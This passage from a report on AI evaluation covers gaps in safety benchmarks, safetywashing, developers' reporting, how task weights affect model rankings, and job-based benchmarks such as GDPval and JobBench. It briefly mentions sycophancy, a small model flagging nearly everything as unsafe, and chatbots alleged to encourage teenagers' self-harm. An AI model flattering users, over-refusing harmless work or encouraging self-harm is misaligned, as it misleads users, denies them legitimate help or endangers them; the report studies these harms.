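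Better coverage wouldn't remove the problem of rare failures. Emmerson and colleagues reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated workplace, with documents and pressure to finish the job. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item instead of the average, the scores of 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points. For a failure that could be very serious, the worst response is arguably more informative than the average. Many readers may miss the distinction, though. Of 21 people who tried the project's website, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it doesn't represent.

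Most safety benchmarks also test for problems that researchers already know about. In Yu and colleagues' review, 170 of the 210 benchmarks tested predefined risks with predetermined prompts, and only two could reveal wholly unforeseen risks. Surveys about which risks matter most have the same weakness, since people can't rank a risk that nobody has thought of.

### What companies report and researchers study

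Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at harms closer to the public's concerns. They read 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough for readers to properly understand the evaluation), on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

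Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Much of that difference comes from the method, because the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for these topics, whereas a developer's report got a 0 for every topic it left out. The differences between topics are more informative. Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, and only 8% of their reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

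Privacy got little coverage, although both the public and practitioners rate it highly. None of the 22 sampled models released between April and June 2025 came with even a vague mention of a privacy evaluation. The average score rose to 0.64 out of 3 in the next quarter, which was still low.

Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The earlier quarter had only four releases, and the mix of companies changed, but Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines within individual companies. Bias reporting also declined, although it partly recovered in the last quarter they studied.

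They interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models to find out why. One said that companies run such evaluations if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was "not a priority right now" and mentioned the political climate. Companies paid more attention to toxic content because it could damage their reputation. In these accounts, developers respond to outside priorities, mainly those of customers and regulators. The scores measure only how fully developers reported an evaluation, so a company could score well with a poor test, or badly because it kept a good one private.

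Research papers also have gaps in what they cover. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. The companies concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias.

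Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for topics that matter once people use a model, such as misinformation, medical and financial use, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with any of them. These are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so they don't show what share of safety research was on these topics. The keywords were also narrow. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", and would have missed a paper about advice to patients that contained none of them.

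Even so, Strauss and colleagues found only 22 papers on sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), persuasion, addictive design and similar behaviour, after dividing credit between co-authors' institutions. None was about addiction or about people forming relationships with chatbots. The study counted papers rather than benchmarks, but a good test of a harm is less likely to exist when there is little research on it.

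### Do safety scores measure safety?

All these counts depend on the assumption that a test labelled as a safety test measures safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already cast doubt on that assumption in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was 71%. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and various safety benchmarks, each scored so that higher meant safer.

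| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

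For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The first three safety benchmarks were therefore at least as closely related to general capability as ordinary capability tests are to each other. A company could improve its results on them just by training a bigger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

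A benchmark can be valid even if it correlates highly with capability. If stronger models make fewer false statements, a good test of false statements will correlate with capability, and a hospital would still want the score. But the score would be a poor guide to whether safety research had achieved anything beyond what a stronger model would have brought. The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on so few models. By the formula used earlier for the clinical activities, the 95% interval for BBQ runs from about −0.66 to 0.02.

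The models in that study are now old, but newer work has found similar problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks because they couldn't separate the models or had formatting problems. Scores on the remaining tests of bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to scores on other tests of the same trait. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour, so safety scores don't always improve with capability.

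Their result for BBQ matters most for the counts above, because BBQ supplied 96% of the bias questions in Prandi and colleagues' sample. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests. BBQ also has a bias score, but developers report accuracy more often, and Desai and colleagues note that accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. So although bias has one of the highest question counts, developers may be reporting very little about it.

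Safety tests may agree only weakly because some of them are bad, or because safety covers many different things. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three benchmarks for agents on the same 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. A weak model may do well on this test partly because it can't finish the task. Llama came last at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' work, because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. A buyer who saw only one of these scores could easily misjudge how safe the model was.

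The same study shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Across the first seven models, the correlation between these two scores was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless ones. Across all 18 models, it was 0.02. When the researchers drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of them had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

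### Experts' choice of effects on users

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, is a newer attempt to test how AI affects its users. It presents 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Researchers and domain experts can propose metrics, but must justify them with evidence such as peer-reviewed research. Each metric describes a behaviour that a reader could observe in a conversation and classes it as good or bad for the user. For example, guiding a student towards their own solution counts as good.

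The team tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, or six for each model on each metric. A language model judged the results, and it agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The models showed the good behaviours 68.7% of the time but avoided the bad ones only 53.1%. The models did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided bad behaviour in just 16.3% of tests. Their strengths included privacy and emotional support. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 for being helpful, so a benchmark that measured only helpfulness would miss most of the difference between them.

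ImpactBench covers effects that the European code's four risks mostly leave out. It also tests long conversations, whereas 68% of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review used single exchanges. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues invite researchers and experts to choose the metrics. The conversations represent users of different ages and backgrounds, but simulating a teenager doesn't show which effects real teenagers care about. Their answers might well differ from the experts'. For example, a student with an essay due tomorrow may count a finished essay as help, although an expert on learning would count it as harm.

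### Which gaps appear on which rankings

The surveys asked about different things, so no specific risk appears on every list, and it isn't possible to name a gap that all the groups would put first. The gaps differ in who would care about them:

| Risk | Who puts it near the top | How well it is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Specialists and the EU code | Few direct questions and few papers |
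| Cyberattacks, CBRN attacks and loss of control | Specialists and the EU code | Almost absent from general benchmarks, but public tests exist |
| Privacy | The public and practitioners | Little in developers' reports |
| Bias | Practitioners | Many questions, nearly all from BBQ |
| Environmental costs | None of these groups | Little in developers' recent reports |

Manipulation is probably the most neglected topic, because general benchmarks rarely test it directly and there is little company research on it. For cyberattacks and weapons, the complaint is more about which tests developers choose to publish. Privacy is a gap mainly from the point of view of the public and practitioners. Environmental impact also gets little coverage, but neither group put sustainability in its top five of the 12 values in Jakesch and colleagues' survey. The lack of reporting doesn't conflict with these rankings,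 though people living near a data centre might rank sustainability differently.

Records of actual harm could provide another ranking, and Strauss and colleagues suggest using lawsuits as an early guide. By spring 2025, AI developers faced nearly 30 suits over copyright, but the researchers counted only five papers on the subject. Families had also sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, saying its bots were addictive and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. No paper in the sample dealt with addiction. The comparison is rough, because a lawsuit requires a victim who knows about the harm and can afford a lawyer. Public databases of AI incidents are also patchy, and a ranking based on them would give little weight to a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, which is one argument for not relying on them alone.

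None of these studies correlates the amount of safety testing with anyone's ranking of risks. A study that did could use the European code's 22 capabilities and tendencies, since Prandi and colleagues have already counted questions for each. Researchers would still have to repeat the count with benchmarks designed to test safety, and ask the public and specialists to rate the 22 categories. With that many categories, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.57, but could easily miss a weaker one.

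## Would weighting tasks by users' priorities change which model looks best?

Weighting tasks by users' priorities would probably not change the order of a long list of models much, but it could easily change which one comes first. The weights matter little if models that do well on one task also do well on the others, as they usually do on public benchmarks. They matter more when the best models have similar scores, which is when a buyer most needs help choosing.

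### How much weights can change a ranking

An overall score is usually a weighted sum of task scores. If a model scores z₁ on the first task, z₂ on the second and so on, its total is

T = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + …

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose a benchmark's makers use the weights w, and users would prefer another set, v. The correlation between the two totals shows how similarly they would rank the models.

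To calculate it, first standardise the scores, so that on every task the models have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that scores on any two tasks have the same correlation, ρ. The covariance of the two totals is the sum of all the products wᵢ·vⱼ, each multiplied by the correlation between tasks i and j. That correlation is 1 if i and j are the same task and ρ if they aren't. Let w·v stand for w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, the products that pair a task with itself. All the products add up to 1, because each set of weights does, so those that pair different tasks add up to 1 − w·v. The covariance is therefore

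w·v + ρ·(1 − w·v) = ρ + (1 − ρ)·w·v

The same steps give the variance of each total, with the sum of its squared weights, |w|² or |v|², in place of w·v. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = [ρ + (1 − ρ)·w·v] / √([ρ + (1 − ρ)·|w|²]·[ρ + (1 − ρ)·|v|²])

In an extreme case, there are ten tasks, of which the makers count only the first five, weighted equally, and users care only about the last five, also equally. Then w·v is 0 and each sum of squares is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If ρ is 0.8, the totals correlate at 0.8/0.84, or about 0.95, although they have no task in common. If ρ is 0.3, they correlate at only 0.68. With roughly bell-shaped scores, the two totals would put a random pair of models in the same order about 90% of the time when ρ is 0.8 and 74% when it is 0.3.

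The hospital benchmark from the earlier examples is less extreme, although half its items covered unusual diagnoses, which had only 3% of the importance. Total scores weighted by share of items would correlate with those weighted by share of importance at 0.96 if ρ were 0.8, and at 0.78 if ρ were 0.3.

Many leaderboards average raw percentages instead of standardised scores. A task's influence on the ranking then depends on both its weight and how widely the models' scores vary. Suppose the hospital gives visit notes 45% of the weight and unusual diagnoses 3%, and models score between 88% and 92% on notes and between 20% and 80% on diagnoses. The range is 15 times as wide for diagnoses, so the two tasks would affect the ranking about equally.

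### Why psychologists often ignore weights

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (Wilks, 1938) proved that if a total combines enough positively correlated measures, almost any weights give nearly the same result. In the formula, when each total spreads its weight over many tasks, w·v and the sums of squares become very small, so the correlation approaches 1. With 100 tasks instead of ten, two totals with no task in common would correlate at 0.96 even if ρ were only 0.3.

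Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much worse a prediction becomes when every measure gets the same weight instead of its own best weight. Suppose three unrelated measures predict an outcome, and the best weight for each could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Giving all three a weight of 0.5 explains less of the outcome's variance, by an average of 1/48 per measure, or about 6% in total. (Wainer gave 1/96 because of a calculation error.) Equal weights can even predict new cases better, because weights fitted to one sample partly reflect chance features of that sample. Benchmark weights based on the priorities of only ten doctors could have the same problem.

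But Wainer's result doesn't apply to every benchmark. It assumes a range of weights that excludes measures that should count for almost nothing, and a benchmark may contain many tasks that its users would give no weight at all. It also requires the measures to correlate positively, and some safety tests don't correlate positively with capability. MACHIAVELLI, the text-game test described earlier, had a correlation of −0.50 with general capability. If a buyer gave equal weight to capability and to a safety test like that, the total would correlate at only 0.5 with capability alone, compared with 0.87 if the safety test's correlation with capability were +0.50. Weights are therefore more likely to matter when users care about safety as well as capability, and ImpactBench reports that its rankings shift with the weights.

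### How closely scores on different tests agree

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, agreed slightly more (0.79) than benchmarks in different categories (0.68), although one paragraph of Epoch's analysis swaps these two figures. Some pairs had only five models in common, so the correlations for individual pairs are rough.

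In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 openly available models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, that corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.71, which is close to Epoch's result, although Zhang and colleagues call the agreement modest and Epoch calls the agreement in its own data high.

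*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used a much larger sample of 4,395 models, but tested them only on the 19 kinds of multiple-choice puzzle in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average rank correlation was 0.64. Kearns also cites earlier studies of other test collections, which found average correlations of 0.56 for 29 models and 0.73 for 591.

The last column of this table shows the result of applying the formula to these averages, for two totals of five tests each, with no tests in common.

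| Data | Average or median correlation between tests | Correlation between the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Kearns | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Kearns, allowing for model size | 0.48 | 0.82 |

These are optimistic estimates because the formula assumes that all tests are equally related. In Kearns's data, the correlations ranged from 0.11, between a test of sports knowledge and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tests of recalling facts from a list. If users' priorities all fall in one category and the benchmark's tests in another, the weights matter more. Suppose each total uses five tests from its own category, and the correlations are Epoch's 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. The totals then correlate at

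0.68 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.79) = 0.82

instead of 0.93. Adding more tests of the same kinds could raise this only to 0.68/0.79, or 0.86. The reassuring result for large numbers of tests therefore depends on users and benchmark makers choosing from the same general pool of tasks.

### Why the scores agree

Some of the agreement exists because the comparisons include models that no buyer would choose between. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. METR Time Horizons, one test in its data, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, but a company choosing a model today will compare a few recent ones. By the range-restriction formula used earlier, a correlation of 0.73 across all models would fall to about 0.34 among models whose scores on one of the tests vary only a third as much. Two totals with no tests in common would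 then correlate at about 0.72.

Size matters too, because larger models tend to do better at everything. When Kearns allowed for each model's number of parameters (the adjustable values learned in training), the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain many test scores. A standard version found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzles shared. Kearns considers it a stand-in for size. In a version that included size and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

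However, most of this seems to come from the curve, since a version with the curve but without size gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns's results are good evidence that size contributes to the agreement, but weaker evidence that the general factor is only size.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for underlying dimensions in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. The largest dimension gave every benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half the variation. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation ρ, the largest dimension accounts for ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of the variation, so this result roughly corresponds to an average correlation just under 0.5. Epoch had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they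 were.

The second dimension was only borderline significant, but it shows where weighting tasks could change the ranking. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Those models are now old, but a company that wanted an office assistant could reasonably have ranked the two developers' models differently from a laboratory that wanted help with advanced mathematics.

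### Rankings carry over better than scores

In image recognition, the choice of test hardly affected which models came out best. In the article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems mentioned earlier, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt says that popular models ranked largely the same on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images meant to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The models' accuracies, however, didn't carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that benchmarks mainly produce rankings, and that people should not expect the scores to hold elsewhere.

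Hardt argues that this stability doesn't extend to combined rankings of language models. If it did, users could worry much less about the choice of tasks. The image models in these comparisons were trained on the same data, whereas each language model's developer chooses what to train it on. One language model may therefore rank higher than another only because its training included more material like the test.

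Zhang and colleagues removed much of this difference by giving every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The choice of benchmark may therefore matter less to an organisation that plans to train a model further on its own work. The lower figure is more relevant if the organisation will use the model as supplied. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, and some were versions of GPT-2, so the improvement might differ for the largest current models.

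Combining tasks can also make a ranking unstable. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third, and a leaderboard averages their ranks. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. The leaderboard then adds two weaker models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but rank between B and A on the third. A now ranks fourth on that task, so its average rises to 2 while B's stays at 1.67. B takes the lead even though neither model's answers have changed.

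Zhang and Hardt, in *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks in a benchmark disagreed about the models, the more its overall ranking changed after trivial alterations. This makes it difficult to cover everything that users care about and still produce one dependable ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings varied substantially even between subjects within a single benchmark, MMLU, and warned that people should take this into account before naming a top model.

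### A bank's regrouping of 452 benchmarks

Hudson's study for banks shows the effect of different weights on a large set of real scores. It covers 288 models from 25 organisations, using results published by June 2026. Within each O\*NET work activity, Hudson treats every benchmark as a series of matches between models, where the higher scorer wins and gains rating points, as in chess. Hudson then averages the activity ratings to rate the models in 38 areas of banking, such as payments or regulations and compliance.

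A benchmark's weight determines how many points a match is worth. It is the product of three factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how widely the ten best recent scores are spread, what share of recent models have a score, and how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 would get a weight of only 0.054, so its matches would be worth very few points even though it separates the best models well.

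Hudson compared this scheme with equal weights and two simpler schemes in four areas of banking. The choice of weights made little difference to the general order of the models. The average rank correlation was lowest between equal weights and the full formula, at about 0.91.

The weights did change the winner in one case. For IT management, the first and second models swapped places when the weights depended only on the spread of scores, and the model in eighth place fell to twelfth. The same three models still filled the top three places, which Hudson describes as stable. A bank looking for a shortlist could ignore these changes, but a bank that wanted only the highest-rated model would have chosen a different one.

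None of these weights reflects what bank staff or customers consider important. Hudson acknowledges that a specialised compliance test would get little weight if few developers reported a score on it, however relevant it was to a bank. Choosing an area of banking is closer to stating a priority, and Hudson reports that the leading models vary substantially between areas. Some of that variation may be because developers report different benchmarks. But the areas also share many benchmarks, which makes their rankings look more alike than they would with separate tests.

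### The same order can lead to a different decision

The system in the earlier example answered 90% of a hospital's exam questions correctly and wrote acceptable summaries for 40% of its patient records. Suppose a rival scores 80% and 30%. With three-quarters of the weight on exams, the first system totals 77.5% and the rival 67.5%. With equal weights, they total 65% and 55%. The first system would score higher with any weights because it is better at both tasks. But if the hospital requires a total of at least 70%, it would accept the first system when exams get three-quarters of the weight and reject both systems when the weights are equal.

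A high correlation between total scores is therefore of little use to a buyer or regulator who has set a threshold, or to anyone who wants to know how much of a job AI can do. GDPval and JobBench give quite different scores even though both start from people's jobs.

### When the best models are close together

Suppose that, across models, a benchmark's total score correlates at 0.95 with a total weighted by users' priorities, and both are roughly bell-shaped. If one model leads another by a full standard deviation on the benchmark, the chance that weighting by users' priorities would reverse their order is about 2%. If the lead is a tenth of a standard deviation, the chance is about 41%. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to which models are strong, but little help in choosing between two models with such close scores.

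Two models with similar overall scores can differ widely on individual tasks, so weighting the tasks can change which model leads. A model that scores 90% on coding and 60% on writing ties with one that scores 60% on coding and 90% on writing if the tasks count equally. If coding gets 60% of the weight, the first model leads by 78% to 72%. If two models are close on every task, it may not matter which one a buyer picks.

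Users may know the order of their priorities but not the exact weights. Sometimes the order is enough. List the tasks from most to least important, then work out each model's average on the first task, on the first two, on the first three, and so on. If one model leads at every step, it wins with any weights that follow the order of importance, because every such set of weights is a mixture of these averages. Here are two invented models on the hospital's five tasks:

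| Task, in order of importance | Model A | Model B | Average so far, A | Average so far, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing visit notes | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Checking prescriptions | 80% | 85% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Answering patients' messages | 70% | 72% | 80% | 79% |
| Diagnosing unusual cases | 60% | 58% | 75% | 73.8% |
| Filling in insurance forms | 50% | 52% | 70% | 69.4% |

Model A is worse at three of the five tasks, but it leads at every step, so the hospital can choose it without deciding exactly how much more notes matter than prescriptions. If the leader changed partway down the table, the choice would depend on the exact weights, and the hospital would need to ask its doctors more detailed questions.

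### Tasks with no score

Reweighting can't help with a task that no benchmark covers. Of the 41 work activities in Hudson's study, 17 had no public benchmark, including coaching people, and resolving conflicts and negotiating. Hudson lists negotiation as one of the activities in sales. If a bank decided it was the most important one, raising its weight would change nothing, because no model has a score for it.

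The usual solution is to drop the missing tasks and scale up the remaining weights. That amounts to assuming that each model would do as well on the untested tasks as it does on average on the tested ones. Let m be the share of importance that belongs to untested tasks, and g one model's lead on the tested ones. The other model would be better overall if its lead on the untested tasks were more than

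g·(1 − m) / m

If one model leads by 5 points on the tested tasks, and the untested tasks account for 30% of the total importance, the second model would need to be about 12 points better on the untested tasks to match it overall. If the untested tasks account for half the importance, it would need to be 5 points better on them.

The chance of such a reversal depends partly on why scores on the tested tasks are correlated. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects all tasks, so a model that leads on the tested tasks will probably lead on the others too. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Developers have less reason to work on abilities that no benchmark measures, so in that world a high correlation among tested tasks would be weak evidence about performance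 on untested ones.

Epoch thinks the pattern in Claude's scores is slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. One could test this view by building a benchmark for something unusual and checking whether the scores track general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

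## What has happened when benchmarks were built from users' priorities?

Several recent benchmarks take their tasks from people's jobs, using wages, workers' wishes or clients' spending to decide what to test. The best models scored below 50% on them at first and have improved quickly since. But the tasks are often longer or messier than those in older benchmarks, and the marking is sometimes stricter, so a low score doesn't show that models are worse at the work people care about most.

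### Turning importance into items

A test blueprint is a plan that sets how many items a test has for each task. Benchmark makers could write one from survey results, as the makers of licensing exams do. If the test has N items and a task has a share w of the importance, the simplest plan gives that task

n = N·w

items. Suppose the hospital's billing software team divides 100 points among four kinds of work, and someone uses the averages to plan a 100-item benchmark. The last column gives an invented model's accuracy.

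| Task | Importance | Items in proportion | Items with a minimum of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing changes | 40% | 40 | 34 | 50% |
| Finding out what the billing office wants | 30% | 30 | 26 | 40% |
| Fixing bugs | 20% | 20 | 20 | 90% |
| Writing documentation | 10% | 10 | 20 | 80% |

The model scores 58% when the 100 items are allocated in proportion to importance, but it would have scored 90% if all of them had been bugs.

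Ten items are too few to judge documentation on its own. If the model gets 8 of them right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. With 20 items and 16 right, the range narrows to between 58% and 92%. But the extra items also raise the overall score to about 61%, because the model is good at documentation. The makers can correct this by averaging the accuracy on each task, weighted by the original importance shares, which brings the score back to 58%. The number of items then affects only how precisely they measure each task, not how much the task counts toward the overall score.

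The shares don't determine which code reviews to include. If the makers pick 40 that current models fail, the benchmark will have the right balance of tasks but a poor sample of reviews. A fuller blueprint would also specify how many reviews should be routine and how many difficult.

### Choosing tasks by economic weight

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations whose workers earn the most in total, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's work tasks were digital, after weighting by O\*NET's ratings of how relevant, important and frequent each task is. Importance ratings therefore helped decide which occupations to include, but not how many benchmark tasks each one got. Every occupation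 has about 30, regardless of its workers' total earnings.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment from a client's request and a price list. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Others in the same occupation rated how representative each task was, and each task received an average of five human reviews.

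Another professional compares the model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work is judged at least as good. Each comparison takes over an hour and depends partly on taste, since two professionals agreed only 71% of the time.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6% on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached 83.0%. This doesn't mean that it did 83% of the tasks acceptably, because ties with the professional's version count in its favour and that version may itself have had faults.

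### Choosing tasks that workers want to hand over

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object in *JobBench* that benchmarks like GDPval test agents on valuable work they could take over, whether or not people want to give it to them. The team built 130 tasks in 35 occupations from the WORKBank survey of American workers. They kept occupations where workers' average desire for automation was above 3 out of 5, then ranked those by total wages. Within each occupation, they kept duties that also rated above 3 and that they could set up on a computer, supply with files and grade.

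Workers' wishes therefore acted as a cut-off. A duty rated 3.1 qualified just as one rated 4.9 did, and wages largely determined which eligible occupations were included, so JobBench and GDPval are more alike than the contrast between wishes and wages suggests.

Reporters most wanted help checking reference materials. Li and colleagues point out that in a GDPval task for reporters, the agent receives a packet of sources and has to produce an edited article, whereas in their JobBench task it has to reconcile water-quality data from several years with official guidance. But a JobBench task can also include work that nobody asked to hand over. A reporter's assignment on the JobBench website includes a pitch memo arguing for a story, which many reporters would presumably rather write themselves.

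Half of the tasks form a main set and half an easy set. Tasks average 35.6 yes/no criteria each, grouped into chains, and an agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. At release, the best result on the main set was 45.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7. By September 2026, the best was 65.7%, by Claude Opus 5, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 64.9%. Those figures come from Meta's own scorecard, which eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3* reproduces.

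The main set has fewer than two tasks per occupation, so its results for a single occupation are very rough. GPT-5.2 scored 88% on the work of human resources specialists and the newer GPT-5.4 scored only 56%, although GPT-5.4 did better overall. A human resources department shouldn't use these two scores to choose between the models.

Li and colleagues hoped JobBench would redirect developers towards work that people want to delegate. Developers did at least notice the benchmark, and by July 2026 Meta had advertised its JobBench result when launching a model, according to *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, published by ACTION, a research institute that supported the project.

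If developers start training for such tasks, a good score may become a weaker sign of ability at other work. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares two of the company's models on tasks that Meta targeted late in training and on tasks it didn't target. At a given score on the targeted tasks, the newer model did better on the untargeted ones than the older model's results would predict. Two models with equal scores on a popular benchmark may therefore differ in how well they handle the rest of someone's job.

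### Priorities of clinicians, clients and others

Clinicians checked MedHELM's list of medical tasks. To turn the list into a blueprint, they would also need to weight the tasks.

Mitts surveyed people about the skills needed to answer questions about videos, then divided the two skills rated highest for Perception Test into smaller ones. Prioritising, for example, became focusing, changing priorities and filtering out distractions. Mitts then proposed questions about each smaller skill, such as whether a model can update its priorities as a scene changes, but left it to later work to turn them into a validated test, so there are no model scores yet.

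As in any survey about existing benchmarks, participants couldn't identify missing types of questions. They also often assumed an AI's wrong answers were right, and some doubted their own answers when the AI gave different ones. Their views may be useful for choosing criteria but would be a poor basis for grading answers.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, such as product animations or a musical arrangement. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that clients paid an average of $600 per project and that freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on each. The clients clearly wanted this work done, but the projects are mostly design and multimedia because graders had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening.

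At first, the best agent matched the freelancers on only 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the rise isn't entirely due to better models.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). They expect the most advanced models to matter mainly in a few fields, because many tasks don't justify the models' price. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and AI research that speeds up further AI research. This selection makes sense for an investor following the most advanced models, but it would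 be little use to a city government choosing an office assistant.

Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The best score was 30% in February 2026. By September it was 75.5% on a revised version of the benchmark, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

| Benchmark | Basis for choosing the work | Early best score | Later best score |
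|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Economic output and total pay | 47.6% | 83.0% |
| JobBench | Workers' wish to delegate, then total pay | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects that clients had paid for | 2.5% | 15.8% |
| APEX-Agents | Three well-paid professions | 30% | 75.5% (revised version) |

The percentages measure different things. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure how often a model's work is at least as good as a professional's, and the other two score work against a list of requirements.

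### Different tasks or harder ones?

It is tempting to conclude from JobBench's lower scores that models are worse at the work people want to hand over. To test this, researchers would have to vary the choice of tasks and their difficulty separately. Here are some invented scores for one model:

| | Tasks workers would rather keep | Tasks workers want to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Short and tidy | 75% | 70% |
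| Long and messy | 45% | 40% |

Of the 35-point gap between the 75% and the 40%, 5 points come from the choice of tasks and 30 from making the tasks harder.

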